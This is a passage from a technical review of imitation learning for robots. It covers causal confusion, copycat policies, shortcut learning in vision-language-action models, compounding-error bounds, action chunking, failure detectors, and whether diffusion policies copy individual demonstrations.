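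On MountainCar and Hopper, the first version performed nearly as well as the original clones after tens of episodes, and the researchers confirmed that it had selected the true causes. GAIL, which trains a policy until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match the first version on Hopper. The second version improved on the confounded clones after a few questions. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the situations a clone gets into, needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

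The Atari games have no ready-made list of features, so another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat. Choosing by reward then recovered the rest of the loss in Pong and UpNDown and helped in Enduro, but asking the expert was ineffective. The researchers think agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. The method also works less well when the features are not cleanly separated. After the researchers scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed several features, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the first version and from −140 to −165 with the second.

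When the method works, the causal graph it selects partly explains the policy. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues randomised the features that the method had marked as irrelevant and redrew the screen. Only the planted digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place. An engineer can learn from this what the policy responds to, but not why it moves the paddle up at a given moment.

The demonstrations alone would not have been enough to find this graph. Standard causal discovery methods select features that still predict the action once the past is known. In the confounded MountainCar data, two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the planted feature shared 0.654. After the researchers accounted for the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the true causes and 0.027 for the planted feature, so a standard method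 would reject all three as causes. The previous state and action fully determine the car's present state, so the present state adds almost no information about the expert's action, even though the expert responds to it.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe an intervention that needs no reward and no further questions to the expert. They start each demonstration from a state they set at random. At that point no earlier actions have linked the features, so a feature that depends on none of the quantities they set can't be one the expert needed, and the program masks it.

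In one of two simulated tasks, a coloured square in the corner of the image showed the previous push on a cart. The program masked the square, and the resulting policy performed almost as well as one trained with it painted over by hand. On the other task, steering a jointed arm, a performance gap remained, probably because the features were not fully separated. The method assumes that irrelevant features don't mislead the expert and that somebody can set the system's starting state, which is easy with a simulated cart but much harder with a car in traffic.

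### Copying the previous action

The brake light shows what the driver did a moment ago, so a policy that follows it is copying the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem and argue, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, that it accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion. For example, a driver waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right at every step except the one at which the driver starts to move, but when the policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous action and never starts.

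Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's successive actions are similar and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Removing the previous action from the input is not enough because, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out, cloned policies commonly recover it from the sequence of observations. In driving, two successive images show whether the car is moving, and therefore roughly what the driver was doing.

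To detect copying, Wen and colleagues tested how well a small network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. They tested experts and cloned policies for six simulated robots, with the clones seeing joint positions at two successive moments. The clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's for all six robots. The prediction error was about eight times lower for the clone than for the expert on a hopping robot, and nearly forty times lower on a humanoid. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones controlling a running robot never got it moving.

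Giving the policy only the present observation prevents copying, but it also removes useful information such as speed. The running robot's clone scored −38 with one observation and 820 with two, while the expert scored 1,336. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the history and tried to remove only the part that encourages copying. During training, a second network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and the policy learns features that make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy is not rewarded for removing information that the two actions share, which it needs for its own prediction. A further penalty on the total amount of information encourages the policy to drop other irrelevant details.

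| Simulated robot | Ordinary clone | Clone with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Two-legged walker | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Runner | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The scores are average rewards. For the hopping robot, a version without the extra penalty had about ten times the ordinary clone's error in predicting the expert's next action, but earned more than twice the reward. An engineer who chose between the two by their error on demonstrations would pick the policy that earned less reward.

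This remedy needs no intervention and no expert, but the researchers must know in advance which feature is misleading. It also brought no significant improvement when the policy worked from images, as most robot policies now do.

A related fault turned up in a 2026 method for correcting VLAs. A VLA with fixed parameters proposes an action b, a human operator takes over and performs h, and a small added network learns the correction Δ = h − b. It seems natural to show this network the VLA's proposal. But as Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, point out, the error of the correction is then

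Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h,

which is the error of a policy that outputs b + Δ and tries to imitate the operator directly. The added network can cancel b exactly because b is one of its inputs. It therefore has to learn the whole task from a few corrections, and the VLA's skill goes to waste. More data wouldn't change this.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the VLA alone succeeded in 57.5% of runs. Adding a correction network that did not see b raised this to 95.0%, while adding one that did see b lowered it to 40.0%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network relies on the VLA's proposal when it should rely on what made the operator step in. The label is debatable, since b is by definition part of the quantity the network has to predict. Withholding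 b from the network is sound advice either way, and it takes no extra work.

Researchers also disagree about the older cases. Guo and colleagues note that one earlier paper blamed covariate shift rather than causal confusion. The two explanations can both be true for the brake light, where the policy relies on the wrong feature and its own driving makes that feature misleading. Guo and colleagues also judge that each known case has needed its own fix or the costly help of an expert on call, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

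### Causes that nobody recorded

The recording had no sound, so a search through the recorded features cannot find the phone call that led to the robot's pause halfway to the shelf. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish two kinds of hidden influence in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. The expert knows about one kind, such as the phone call, and responds to it. The other kind is noise that affects both the recorded states and actions without the expert's knowledge, as a gust of wind might.

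The recorded action at time t is then the expert's intended action plus noise:

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ,

where sₜ is the recorded state, uₜ is what only the expert knew and εₜ is the noise. An ordinary clone that sees the history learns part of the noise as well, because recent states carry traces of it. Shao and colleagues remove this bias by using only the part of the history that is at least k steps old to predict the present. If noise fades within k steps, the old history has no connection with the present noise, and whatever it predicts about the action must come from the expert's intentions.

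This method works with a fixed set of demonstrations, but k or an upper limit on it must be known, and the noise in the action must be additive. A larger k also makes the old history less informative about the present. Where the action depended on something only the expert knew, the method can at best average over the possibilities that fit the history. Nothing in the cup recording indicates that the phone call is coming, so this average would still include some of the pause.

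### Shortcuts in vision-language-action models

VLAs also rely on features that have nothing to do with the task, even though they learn from far larger and more varied collections of demonstrations. VLA researchers usually call this shortcut learning. It affects smaller policies too. For example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a bookshelf task in which a background colour misled the diffusion policy.

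Open X-Embodiment, a widely used pool of robot datasets from many laboratories, contains over a million demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this pool. When instructed to "put the spoon on the towel", all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The pool includes both tasks, but in datasets from different sources.

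Xing and colleagues blame the way such pools come together. Each laboratory films a few tasks in a few settings, and the settings hardly overlap. A policy can then tell from the look of the scene which dataset it resembles, and from that which task is likely. The researchers measure this link between relevant features, such as the target object, and irrelevant ones, such as the camera position, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large datasets with nothing in common, the link is

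4 / (C + 4),

where C measures the total variety inside the datasets, in bits. If one laboratory films only spoons from the left and the other only cans from the right, C is 0 and the link is 1. With two equally common objects and two equally common camera positions in each laboratory, C is 4 and the link falls to ½. With four of each, it falls to ⅓. Overlap between the datasets can reduce it further, down to 0 if they cover the same objects and positions equally often.

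The formula assumes that the object and the camera position vary independently within each dataset. When they don't, more variety can make a policy worse. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. MiniVLA, a small VLA, then failed every test on unfamiliar combinations of task and position, because each position now identified the task.

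The researchers fine-tuned π0 on two tasks for a real robot arm, each filmed from a different camera position. They then gave it the instruction for one task with the camera position of the other, and scored its tendency to do the wrong task on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera position each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
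| The same two tasks, plus computer-generated views from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object was not directly relevant to the two test tasks, but the model learned from it that the camera position doesn't determine what to do. This fix is easy for anyone who already suspects the camera, but identifying an unknown shortcut is harder. Xing and colleagues say they have not identified which specific shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment pool, and they have not tried generated images on that scale.

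### Removing a shortcut during training

The data only partly explain this behaviour. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same simulated demonstrations, again with a different camera position for each of two tasks. When the researchers swapped the positions, π0 followed the camera position instead of the instruction in 99% of runs, and π0.5 in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of runs. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA generally made it more prone to shortcuts, and using the replacement with the best scores on general benchmarks did not prevent them.

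Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the models. They took the internal features h from which the model computes its action and compared them with two averages from training: one for the instructed task, and one for the task that normally goes with the camera position. Their measure, the action margin, is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The measure is positive when the features lie closer to the average for the misleading cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, it ranked the models in nearly the same order as their behaviour did (a rank correlation of 0.83), without anyone having to run the robot. Cutting connections inside the models one layer at a time showed that visual information moves the features towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA the instruction moves them back in later layers, and in the models prone to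 shortcuts this correction is weak or reversed.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the one for copycat policies. An extra network learns to predict the task from the visual features, while the visual part of the model learns to make that prediction fail. This makes the instruction a more reliable guide to the task than the visual features. The table gives percentages before and after task scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

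| Model | Followed the cue, swapped positions | Did the instructed task, swapped positions | Success with familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The average for π0.5 combines three training runs with different results. The remedy worked in two, but in the third the model still followed the cue about 90% of the time. In tests on a real two-armed robot, the researchers paired each of two tasks with a cup colour and a background. A variant of SmolVLA succeeded every time with the familiar pairings and never when they were swapped. After task scrubbing, it succeeded every time with the swapped pairings as well.

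Task scrubbing leaves the misleading information in the visual features, where a simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task. Finding a cue inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model acts on it. Measures of influence can also miss a cue that the model does act on. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image instead of scrubbing, their measure put the instruction's share of influence above 90%, yet π0 still followed the cue in 68% of swapped runs. Swapping the cue and watching the robot remains the better test of whether a policy relies on it.

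The remedy also depends on that test. The researchers had to choose how strongly to scrub for each model and task, and they used performance under swapped cues to decide. An engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't choose in the same way. Scrubbing also requires a label for each task, and the researchers have so far tried it only with pairs of tasks.

A second method from 2026 starts from a list of features that shouldn't affect the robot's actions. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made copies of recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds, cameras and image quality. One network learned to represent what stayed the same across the copies of a recording, and another what the alterations had changed. The VLA then learned to predict the first network's representation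 of the next few moments and to base its actions partly on that prediction.

In a simulated test with swapped viewpoints, the ordinary VLA never completed the instructed task, and its tendency to do the wrong one was 0.73. The new method raised success to 0.58 and reduced that tendency to 0.05. A version that predicted ordinary image features still never succeeded, so predicting the future was not enough by itself. On a real robot, the method raised success under swapped cues from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that described the present instead of the future reached 83.3%, so most of the improvement there seems to come from separating relevant from irrelevant information.

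On a benchmark with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, a VLA trained simply by adding altered images to the training data succeeded in 38.2% of runs, against 69.1% for the full method. However, greater robustness may mean less success when conditions are unchanged. The strongest competing model succeeded in 57.7% of runs with those changes and 95.3% without them, compared with 81.6% for the full method without them.

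Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only visual features, and that the same background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another. The method would not have caught the thrust rule of 1992, because airspeed is an instrument reading. Removing airspeed from the inputs would also have made the clone worse, since a pilot needs it for other decisions.

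## Situations the demonstrations do not cover

A policy that relies on the right features can still fail in a situation unlike any in its demonstrations. A neural network produces an output for any input, so the policy still outputs an action, and nothing in that output indicates that the situation was unfamiliar.

The policy's own errors often lead it into situations the demonstrations do not cover. Suppose everyone who recorded the cup demonstrations kept the gripper within a centimetre of the same path to the shelf.

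1. One of the policy's commands is slightly wrong, and the gripper ends up two centimetres to the left of the path.
2. The camera now shows a view that appears in no demonstration.
3. Training never tested the policy on such a view, so its next command is likely to be worse.
4. The gripper moves further from the path, and the next view is even less familiar.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines covariate shift as the difference between the expert's distribution of states, used for training, and the learner's own distribution. Good demonstrators make this problem worse in one way, because they rarely leave the path and so rarely show how to return to it. Pomerleau ran into this when training ALVINN to drive a van, so he had a computer shift the recorded images sideways and calculate the steering command that would bring the van back on course.

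### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the cloned policy, π* is the expert and T is the number of steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. The theorem assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and it holds whether or not the robot can recover from an error.

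The chance that the robot makes an error during the run is at most Tε. After its first error, the robot may be in a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where ε no longer describes its behaviour, so in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. There are at most T such steps, so the bound is T × Tε, or T²ε.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. If it never recovers from an error, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which sums to an expected 37 steps off course over the whole task. If each error affects only the step on which it happens, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

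| What happens after an error | Expected steps off course, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The robot never recovers | 37 |
| The robot stays off course until a second error cancels the first | 29 |
| The robot recovers after five steps | about 5 |
| The robot recovers at once | 1 |

The second row uses a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from a sequence-prediction problem. All four policies are 99% accurate on the demonstrations.

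The bound gives 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, which is the whole run, so it is useless at this error rate. It becomes informative when errors are rarer. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, the robot spends about 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course.

For tasks that allow recovery, Ross and colleagues give a milder bound:

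J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when a gripper drifts two centimetres and large when a glass falls on the floor. But ε now stands for the error rate in the situations that the policy gets into. The original demonstrations don't contain the data needed to measure that rate, so methods such as DAgger collect the expert's actions in those situations.

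### When the length of the task stops mattering

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra found a much more favourable result for policies trained with the negative log-likelihood. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, give the extra cost for a deterministic expert as at most about

T × ln|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate policies from which training chooses. The total cost of a run can be as high as T, so as a share of that maximum the extra cost doesn't depend on the length of the task at all. Earlier analyses had given T²/n.

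With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, ln|Π|/n is about 1.4%. Up to a constant factor, this is an upper bound on the chance that the learned policy departs from the expert at least once during a run, whether the run has 100 steps or 1,000.

The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, while Foster, Block and Misra fix the number of demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as tasks get longer. In the example, a 1.4% chance of error over 100 steps is 0.014% per step. The classical bound then gives 100² × 0.00014 = 1.4 steps, the same as the newer bound.

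This works only if what the policy learns at one step helps it at others. If it needs a separate rule for each of the T steps, with k options per rule, there are kᵀ candidates. The logarithm of that number is T ln k, so the bound again grows with the square of T. The theorem also assumes the expert's policy is among the candidates. If the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same situation, like the demonstrators who passed the post on either side, the guarantee weakens to the square root of ln|Π|/n, or about 12% here.

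### Why continuous commands are different

Both results count an action as right or wrong. That suits a board game, but a robot's command is usually a real number, and a policy will almost never match the expert's number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets within about 1/n of the right answer after n examples and still has an error rate of 100%. In that case ε is 1, and the classical bound guarantees nothing.

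For continuous commands, what matters is how large the errors are and whether they grow. Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. In the strongest form of stability, two runs that start in the same place and whose commands differ by eₖ at step k are never further apart than

C × Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ eₖ

after step t, with ρ below 1. If C is 1 and ρ is 0.9, commands that are all a millimetre off can never move the robot more than 10 mm from where it should be, however long the task.

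Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which a cloned policy's error can grow by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, or about 130 over 100 steps, up to a ceiling. They proved that this can happen even though the robot is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The result covers every learning method that uses only the demonstrations and produces a smooth policy that reacts only to the present state and has the same randomness (or none) in every state.

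The difficulty is that demonstrations without deviations contain no information about how deviations develop. A simplified version of the argument needs only one number, the distance x from the correct path:

next x = ±1.05x + u,

where u is the command and nobody has told the learner whether the sign is plus or minus. The demonstrators stay at x = 0 and send u = 0, so their recordings are identical in both cases. Suppose the policy responds to deviations with u = −1.05x. If the sign is plus, this removes the deviation in one step. If it is minus, the deviation changes sides and becomes 2.1 times larger at every step, so an error of 1 mm exceeds 1.6 m after ten steps. Whatever multiple of x the policy uses, deviations grow under at least one of the signs.

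In the full proof, the robot would stay safe if it received no commands, but the policy must copy the expert, which forces it to react to what it observes. The problem is worse if the robot is unstable without commands, because the error can then double at every step in the hardest tasks, and no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can prevent this.

These worst cases were designed to be hard, so a typical robot arm may not behave this way. But they do show that a stable robot and a good demonstrator don't guarantee a good clone.

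Some VLAs round each command to the nearest bin, which makes actions countable again but adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove. Cao and Xie prove that the resulting loss in performance grows only polynomially with the task's length if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually from one state to the next. Fixed bins suit the second condition better than learned codes for actions, which can have a small rounding error on the demonstrations and still lead to a large loss in performance during a run.

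### Longer chunks and disturbed demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to avoid exponential growth in error. One is to execute actions in chunks, which helps when the robot is stable by itself, and the other is to collect exploratory data.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% at each step while the robot follows a fixed plan, but the policy overreacts whenever it takes a new observation and makes the deviation five times larger. For a chunk of ℓ steps, the deviation changes by a factor of

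5 × 0.9^ℓ.

The factor is 4.5 with one action per observation, so errors grow rapidly, but it falls to 0.6 with 20 actions, so errors die out. The change from growth to decay comes at 16 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the task's length. This protection requires the robot to execute the chunk, and is lost if it predicts 20 actions but uses only the first.

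Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only sends target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. A walking robot generally doesn't meet it and could fall over partway through a chunk of actions.

For such robots, Zhang and colleagues propose adding small random errors to the expert's commands during demonstrations. The robot executes the altered commands, but the computer records the ones the expert intended. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recordings include examples of recovery. The errors push the robot furthest in the directions in which deviations grow most, which is where the policy most needs these examples. Some demonstrations should be recorded without added errors, because the errors also shift the average path. On a simulated running robot, this method did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult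 the expert, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread widely enough. A varied set of demonstrations may therefore be more useful than a larger set of nearly identical ones.

It is less clear whether stability is the main reason chunking works in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common argument that a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to compound its errors. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They ran a chunking policy that, at every step, computed a new chunk from an observation several steps old and used only the action due at that moment.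 This "delayed" policy made a decision at every step yet did as well as ordinary chunking or better, so the number of decisions can't explain the benefit.

Lazzati and colleagues found that acting on older observations reduces compounding by itself. This partly fits the theory, since a delayed policy also doesn't react immediately to its latest deviation. They found that a person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, probably because people react with a delay. In some other tasks a fixed delay wasn't enough, but choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking in every setting they tried. They think a chunking policy works like a group of policies with different delays, which makes it more robust.

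Delays and chunks also affect how to explain an action. If the robot is carrying out the fifteenth action of a chunk, the observation that led to it is 14 steps old, so an explanation that compares the demonstrations with the current camera image uses the wrong image.

### What validation loss leaves out

Validation loss is the average error on held-out demonstrations, so it covers only situations the expert encountered. In the 100-step example, policies with identical accuracy spent from 1 to 37 steps off course.

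As with the confounded clone in Pong, a lower loss can accompany worse behaviour. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary clones on the system from their proof, the validation loss fell during training while performance in actual runs got worse. Random commands did better than every learned policy because the stable system damped their effects. A diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and executing its actions in chunks stopped the exponential growth.

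The same policy can also succeed or fail depending on the motor controller beneath it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses controllers with two settings, stiffness (how hard they pull a joint towards its target) and damping (how strongly they resist its motion). In a standard model of a single joint, the variance of the position error increases with stiffness and decreases with damping. An engineer who picks the settings with the lowest validation loss may therefore pick the wrong ones.

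Average success in real runs is a better measure, but it can hide where a policy has become worse. For example, a policy might succeed 60% of the time from one starting position and 10% from another, then 90% and 0% after more training. Its average would rise from 35% to 45%, even though it would no longer succeed from the second position.

Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, observed this pattern in simulated tasks. They ran policies repeatedly from the same starting positions and measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeded. For large k, this figure peaked early in training and then often declined while average success was still improving. Late in training, the policies fitted the training demonstrations more and more closely, but their error in the last stages of noise removal rose on held-out demonstrations, with the largest increase for observations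 with few similar ones in the training data.

That last finding matters for explanation because it ties the policy's errors to gaps in the demonstrations. The overall validation loss averages the errors in these gaps with errors elsewhere. An engineer can learn more by also plotting the loss against each held-out observation's distance from the nearest training example, but the plot covers only situations that appear in the held-out demonstrations.

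### Detecting unfamiliar situations during a run

The simplest detector measures the distance between the current observation and the nearest one in the demonstrations, and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. Comparing raw pixels works badly because a change in lighting can alter every pixel, so engineers usually compare the internal features of a neural network. The detector then misses changes that those features do not capture. It may also miss new combinations of familiar things, such as the swapped camera positions in Xing and colleagues' experiments.

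Another way to detect situations the demonstrations do not cover is to train several policies separately and see whether they agree. They should agree where the demonstrations determine the action, but may not elsewhere. Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their outputs on the same held-out observations. The outputs grew more similar early in training but later diverged, so the number of alarms from such a detector could depend on when training stopped. Policies can also agree on a wrong action, particularly if they have all learned the same shortcut.

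A third kind of detector looks for signs of failure instead of unfamiliarity. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a monitor called Sentinel, which needs no examples of failure. One part of it compares successive action chunks where they overlap. If the policy plans two seconds of motion and makes a new plan after one second, both plans cover the next second, and a large difference between them suggests erratic behaviour. The other part uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. This second check is necessary because a policy can be consistently wrong. A consistency check would have flagged little in the idling policies of Chen and colleagues. The developers reported in 2024 that the two parts together caught 18% more failures than either part alone.

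A failure detector can miss failures or raise false alarms. Engineers can control the false alarm rate by setting the detector's threshold from successful runs, for instance at a level that only 5% of them exceed. They cannot measure the rate of missed failures until some runs fail.

As a policy improves, a larger share of its failure detector's alarms are false, provided the detector's error rates stay the same. For example, if a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs will catch 90 failures and raise 45 false alarms, so one alarm in three is false. If the robot fails in only 10 runs, the same detector will catch 9 failures and raise about 50 false alarms, so about five alarms in six are false.

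A false-alarm rate can be given per run or per check, and a rate per check is a poor guide to how often the robot will interrupt its owner. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would interrupt 63% of good runs if each run had 100 independent checks. Successive camera images are similar, so real checks are not independent and the true figure would be lower.

### Is "no demonstration resembles this" an explanation?

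Suppose the robot knocks a mug off the shelf, and its log entry for that moment is "no demonstration resembles this". The message doesn't explain why the arm moved left rather than right. The policy's parameters determined the direction, and in a situation unlike any demonstration they could have produced almost any movement.

The message does explain why nobody should have relied on the action. The robot's record of 98 cups out of 100 applies only to conditions like those of the test runs. If the present situation is different, neither that record nor the demonstrators' skill is much reason to trust the action. Knowing this helps an owner decide whether to take over.

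A warning that a situation is unfamiliar can be misleading as an account of what went wrong. In the 100-step example, the first error always happens in a familiar situation, because until then the robot has only been where the expert would have been. On average, a run contains 0.63 first errors and more than 36 later steps off course. A perfect detector of unfamiliar situations could flag all of those later steps and still miss the error that caused them. An engineer reading the log should look at the steps just before the first warning, where there are demonstrations to compare with the policy's action.

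If somebody has moved the shelf, the situation is unfamiliar from the start, so the warning can come before any error. The lack of similar demonstrations is then a plausible cause of the failure, and the engineer can test this by moving the shelf back and running the robot again.

The message would be more helpful if it included the relevant difference, such as "the shelf is 20 cm higher than in any demonstration". The engineer would then know what to change in the test and what to record next. People could also dismiss harmless differences, such as a new tablecloth that may make every image unfamiliar without affecting the robot's success. With only a bare warning, they could not distinguish the tablecloth from a shelf in the wrong place.

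A robot could instead report which expected result is missing. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes skills that generate movements together with predictions of their effects, such as whether the robot will be holding an object. The robot can use these predictions to monitor its progress and make a new plan when something goes wrong. A report such as "The mug should be in the gripper by now, and it isn't" describes the problem in terms of the task, and a person can check it by looking. But a learned model makes these predictions, so they may also be wrong in situations it has never seen.

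## Whether policies copy single demonstrations or generalise from many

How much a demonstration of a similar scene explains the robot's action depends on whether the policy copies single demonstrations or generalises from many. Suppose two demonstrations show the robot grasping a cup at places 10 cm apart, and the cup now stands between them, 4 cm from the first. A policy that copies will follow the path from the first demonstration and may miss the cup. That demonstration then explains nearly everything about the movement, including any odd habit of the person who recorded it. A policy that generalises may combine both demonstrations, and perhaps hundreds of others, to reach the cup. No single demonstration then explains the movement, and deleting one from the training data would probably change little.

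A policy could copy without replaying a whole demonstration, for example by taking one action chunk from one recording and the next chunk from another.

### Thirty recordings of a cup

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies mostly copy their training demonstrations. They trained a standard diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They put the cup in a different position for each demonstration, spacing the positions evenly but leaving a square in the middle empty. With only one demonstration per position, different ways of grasping the same cup could not confuse the results.

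To measure copying, they compared the path r that the robot took with the nearest recorded path, p₁, and the second-nearest, p₂. The similarity score is

S = 1 − d(r, p₁) / d(p₁, p₂),

where d is the average distance between matching points on two paths. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. If the cup stands in the middle of four trained places that form a square, an equal blend of the four paths scores about 0.29, because the centre of a square is 0.71 side lengths from each corner. The score measures resemblance to a recording, not whether the robot grasps the cup.

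| Test | Expected from a policy that generalises | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Cup between trained places | A path in between | Closely followed one of the nearest recorded paths |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | In-between paths, less accurate in the middle | Closely followed recorded paths |
| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Gradually worse actions | Closely followed recorded paths |
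| Extra objects, changed lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog | Worse actions, and erratic ones for the cat and dog | Closely followed recorded paths, sometimes the wrong one |

In the cat and dog test, the researchers replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or dog. The robot still moved almost exactly as in one of the demonstrations. With unfamiliar images, the policy often reproduced the same one or two demonstrations, whatever the image showed.

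In this test, the cup stayed at a trained place and the wrist camera kept its normal image, so a policy that located the cup with the wrist camera and ignored the other image would have moved in the same way. The recorded path is also the correct one for a cup at a trained place, so even a policy that generalised perfectly would score close to 1.

The tests with the cup between the positions used in training are better evidence, because copying and blending lead to different paths there. Two of the seven scenes with altered images are also better evidence, because the policy followed a recording made for a different cup position, even though that path was wrong for the scene.

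The score also depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. A path 1 cm from the nearest demonstration scores 0.9 if that demonstration is 10 cm from the next one, but only 0.5 if it is 2 cm from the next one. Widely spaced demonstrations therefore make a policy appear to copy more. He and colleagues tested one arm on one small dataset, and they expect that policies trained on much larger datasets may start to generalise their actions.

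### The Action Lookup Table

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform about as well. He et al. built one, which they call the Action Lookup Table (ALT).

1. A small network converts the two camera images, and in one version the gripper's position, into a short list of numbers called a code. Training makes the codes for two altered copies of the same moment similar, and the codes for different moments dissimilar.
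2. The program stores the code for every recorded moment, along with the number of the recording and the position within it.
3. During a run, the program computes the code for the present observation and finds the most similar stored code.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold γ, the program raises a warning and the robot performs a safe fallback action. Otherwise the robot replays the recorded actions from the matching moment.

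The researchers compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a program that finds the recording with the most similar pixels. The table gives results for the cup positions used in training.

| Method | Found the right recording | Completed the task | Time per computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |

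ALT was about 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and needed 45.5 MB of memory instead of 5.3 GB. Its success shows that copying is enough for this task at the trained positions, but the diffusion policy could succeed just as often without copying.

The pixel comparison always found the right recording but failed in over a third of runs, possibly because a program must also find the right moment in the recording, and images of an arm near a cup look very similar.

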